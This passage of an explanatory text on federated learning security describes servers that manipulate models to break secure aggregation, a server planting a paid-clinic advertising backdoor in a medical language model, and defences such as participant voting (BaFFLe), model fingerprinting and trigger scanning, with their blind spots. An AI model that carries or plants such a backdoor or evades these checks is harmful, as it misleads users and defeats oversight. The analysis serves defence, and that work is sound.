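A sum that contains only one update might look odd to anyone who checks it, so Pasquini and colleagues also describe a subtler version. The server changes the target's model so that a few entries, perhaps two among millions, have a nonzero gradient only if the training data have a certain property. Everyone else's model always gives zero for those entries. The rest of the sum looks normal, and the server can learn from those few entries whether the target's data have the property.

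The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends verifying that all participants have received the same model. Participants could compare a short fingerprint of the model, or each pair could generate its masks from that fingerprint and its secret seed. With the second method, masks between participants with different models would not cancel, and the server would get only random numbers. Such a check adds little overhead, but it does not stop a server from sending the same harmful model to everyone.

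### A server that plants the backdoor itself

Participants who let the server inspect their updates trust it to use them only to protect the model. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined a server that reads updates to plant a backdoor. In their example, participants jointly train a language model to answer medical questions. When a user adds "Can you suggest a clinic?", the model recommends a clinic that has paid to be advertised.

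The server can always alter the final model, since it has the only copy before release, but it is difficult to do so without making the ordinary answers worse. Zhu and colleagues compared different sources of training text for the backdoor and had another language model grade the answers to ordinary questions from 0 to 10.

| Source of the attacker's text | Advertisement appears (per cent) | Grade for ordinary answers |
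|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 7.69 |
| Text invented by a language model | 93 | 4.67 |
| Another public medical dataset | 32 | 5.75 |
| Participants' own data | 95 | 7.47 |
| Text reconstructed from participants' gradients | 95 | 7.41 |

A good backdoor therefore required text that resembled the participants' data, and the server could produce such text from their gradients. The server worked out which words had probably occurred in the training text and had another language model write questions and answers with those words. It needed to do this for only 5 to 20 per cent of the gradients.

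These figures come from a server that reads each participant's gradient separately, which secure aggregation prevents. The attack may still work on a sum, because the server needs only words that are typical of the field and doesn't need to know who wrote them. But summing makes the words harder to find. The method looks for words whose embeddings fit the limited number of directions in which the training text has moved the model. Each additional participant can add directions, and once there are as many directions as entries in an embedding, every word in the dictionary fits. The protection therefore depends on how much text goes into each sum, and a server could bypass it by sending different models to different participants.

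### Does privacy still justify the loss of inspection?

The attacks on sums weaken the usual justification for giving up inspection, which is that participants get strong privacy in return. A participant who faces a dishonest server and cannot check the model may get almost no privacy. Even so, letting the server read the updates would make privacy worse, because every curious server would then see without effort what it can now learn only with a manipulated model or a good guess at the update. It would also help a server that wants to plant a backdoor.

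There are three common replies to these attacks, and each affects the detection of backdoors differently.

Larger groups make it harder to link a rare word to a person. They give little protection against Ngo and colleagues' test on a large model, and none when different participants are sent different models. They also make outliers harder to see.

Checking that everyone has the same model does not interfere with any defence against backdoors. Hospitals could compare fingerprints of their models directly. Phones can reach one another only through the server, so they would need signatures that the server can't forge or another channel that it can't tamper with.

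Ngo and colleagues call for added noise as the remedy. Adding noise requires a norm bound, which also rules out model replacement. But revealing group totals requires more noise. If the server sees 27 group totals instead of one overall total, each needs as much noise as the overall total would have needed alone, so the shared model ends up with √27, or about 5.2, times as much noise. An operator who wants a formal privacy guarantee therefore has good reason to reveal only the overall total and to look for backdoors in the shared model.

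### Letting participants vote on each model

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), participants decide whether the server should keep each new shared model. The server sends the model to ten randomly chosen participants, along with about 20 earlier accepted models. Each participant tests the new model on their own data and votes. If enough of them vote against it, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model. Nobody has to see an individual update, and the server needs only the vote count.

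The test measures mistakes separately for each category. For birds, for example, a participant calculates what share of its images are birds that the model labels as something else, and what share are other things that the model labels as birds. It then calculates how much each share has changed since the previous model. With ten categories, this gives 20 numbers per round. The participant compares the new set of 20 with those from earlier rounds and votes against the model if the new set is unusually far from its nearest neighbours.

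This can work even if no voter has an image that triggers the backdoor, and in the tests none did. Teaching a model that cars in front of stripes are birds also tends to change how it classifies some other cars or birds. An attacker can correct these side effects on its own images, but not on private images it has never seen.

Andreina and colleagues tested model replacement by one attacker after the model had stabilised. On CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to make the model label cars in front of stripes as birds. On handwritten characters, the attacker mislabelled a whole category, which is much easier to notice than a hidden backdoor. Five of the ten votes were enough to reject a model. The table gives the range of results when only participants voted, across different divisions of the data between participants and the server.

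| Data | Earlier rounds used for comparison | Attacks missed (per cent) | Honest rounds rejected (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0–10 | 0.7–2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0 | 2.1–2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 20–60 | 0–2.1 |
| Handwriting | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Handwriting | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwriting | 30 | 0–10 | 0 |

With 20 earlier rounds for comparison, the voters missed no backdoors and rejected at most 2.9 per cent of honest rounds. At that rate, Google would have lost about 87 of the 3,000 rounds in which it trained its Japanese keyboard model, which seems acceptable. When the server alone tested the model, using its own small dataset, it rejected 11 to 19 per cent of honest CIFAR-10 rounds, so the participants' varied data help.

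The perfect detection rate calls for some caution. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 rounds because it gave the best results in these same tests, and with 10 rounds the voters missed every attack on handwriting. An operator with a new model would have to find the right number without knowing which rounds contain attacks. Each setting was also tested against only three attacks in each of five repetitions.

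Attackers did slightly better when they knew the test and kept only backdoored updates that passed it on their own data. When only the participants tested, these attacks succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts in one division of the data and in none in the other two. When only the server tested, they succeeded in a third of attempts in two of the three divisions. They all failed when the server and participants both voted.

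Malicious participants can also vote, either to approve a backdoored model or to reject honest ones and hold up the training. In the adaptive attacks, up to half of the honest voters failed to notice the backdoor. Andreina and colleagues calculate that a panel of ten can then tolerate at most three malicious members. With three, perhaps only four of the seven honest voters would vote against a backdoored model. The server would have to reject models after four votes against them instead of five, and the three malicious members could then block an honest round if a single honest voter made a mistake.

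Gradual attacks are a bigger gap in the evidence. BaFFLe compares each model with its recent predecessors, and model replacement causes a sudden change. But a rare-input backdoor that grows over hundreds of rounds under a norm bound might change the errors so little each round that the change looks like ordinary learning. Andreina and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. BaFFLe is also better suited to classifiers with few categories. For the keyboard model with 9,502 words, the test would produce about 19,000 numbers per round, and one person's messages are too few to estimate most of them.

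CrowdGuard also relies on participants' data, but it examines their individual models inside protected hardware and can remove a single bad update. BaFFLe needs no special hardware, but it can only accept or reject the combined result. It also requires participants to download the earlier models, which came to about 200 megabytes for the 10-megabyte models in the tests, or roughly 20 megabytes with compression. An 8-billion-parameter language model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so downloading 20 full copies, or about 320 gigabytes, would be impractical.

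### Looking for a trigger nobody knows

Ordinary accuracy tests seldom include the trigger, and even when they do, a working backdoor barely changes the result. If 10 of 10,000 test images show a car in front of stripes, a backdoor that works on all ten lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Such a test can mislead. An operator who compared Zhu and colleagues' models only on ordinary questions would have preferred the ones with advertising backdoors. In a model for mental-health questions, the backdoor worked every time, yet ordinary answers scored 8.49, compared with 8.44 for the intact model. In a model for legal questions, the scores were 7.81 with the backdoor and 7.61 without it.

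A scanner tries to find the trigger by examining the model itself. For an image classifier, one method is to search each category for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to that category. If one category needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, someone may have trained the model to respond to that pattern. This method suits a small patch of pixels that works on every picture, but it suits the striped cars badly because stripes are not one fixed pattern and the backdoor is meant to work only on cars. The search can also raise false alarms, since small changes to a picture make most networks without a backdoor misclassify it too.

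Text presents a different problem, which is the number of possible phrases. The keyboard's dictionary of 9,502 words allows about 860 billion three-word phrases and 8 million billion four-word phrases. At a million phrases per second, testing all the three-word phrases would take ten days, and all the four-word phrases about 260 years. A scanner can instead follow the model's gradients towards promising words, but finding nothing that way is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

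Even if a scanner tries the right phrase, the model's answer may not look suspicious. If the scanner tried "pasta from Astoria is" and got "delicious", nothing about the answer would show that an attacker chose it, because people may really write that. A false answer to a medical question is easier to recognise if the tester knows the correct one.

An operator with limited time can start by testing for outcomes an attacker would gain from. Someone who asked a medical model to recommend a clinic would probably find Zhu and colleagues' advertisement within a few questions, because it appeared in 95 per cent of the answers. Names of companies, products and politicians are also obvious things to test. These tests need no access to updates, so participants who do not trust the server can run them themselves. They will miss an attacker whose motive nobody has thought of.

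### Rejecting a round without finding the sender

When a test of the shared model raises an alarm, the server can go back to the previous model, but it still doesn't know which participants to exclude. Andreina and colleagues accept this, arguing that nobody can prevent participants from submitting harmful updates without inspecting the updates. They aim only to detect a successful attack so that honest participants can react.

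The attacker can then try again. In the CIFAR-10 set-up, with 100 participants and ten per round, one attacker takes part in a tenth of all rounds. If it attacks each time and the voters always notice, training loses a tenth of its rounds. Ten attackers would spoil about two thirds of the rounds, so training would take about three times as long, even though the backdoor never gets in.

If every hospital takes part in every round, the lists of participants are identical, and comparing them cannot expose a repeat attacker. Assigning hospitals to random groups solves this problem. Suppose 50 hospitals, one of them an attacker, are randomly split into five new groups of ten each round, and the attacker's group always stands out. Each honest hospital has a 9/49 chance of being in that group in a given round. After two rounds, between one and two honest hospitals on average have been in the suspicious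 group both times. After four rounds, the expected number that have been in it every time is below 0.1, so the attacker is usually the only hospital left to investigate.

The same records can expose an honest hospital. Each round gives the server five sums over different combinations of the same 50 members. If the members' updates stayed the same from round to round, the server could calculate all 50 updates after 13 rounds. Real updates change, which makes the estimates less accurate, but late in training a hospital with unusual patients may keep pushing the model in much the same direction. The server could then estimate that hospital's contribution from the group totals, just as it would trace an attacker.
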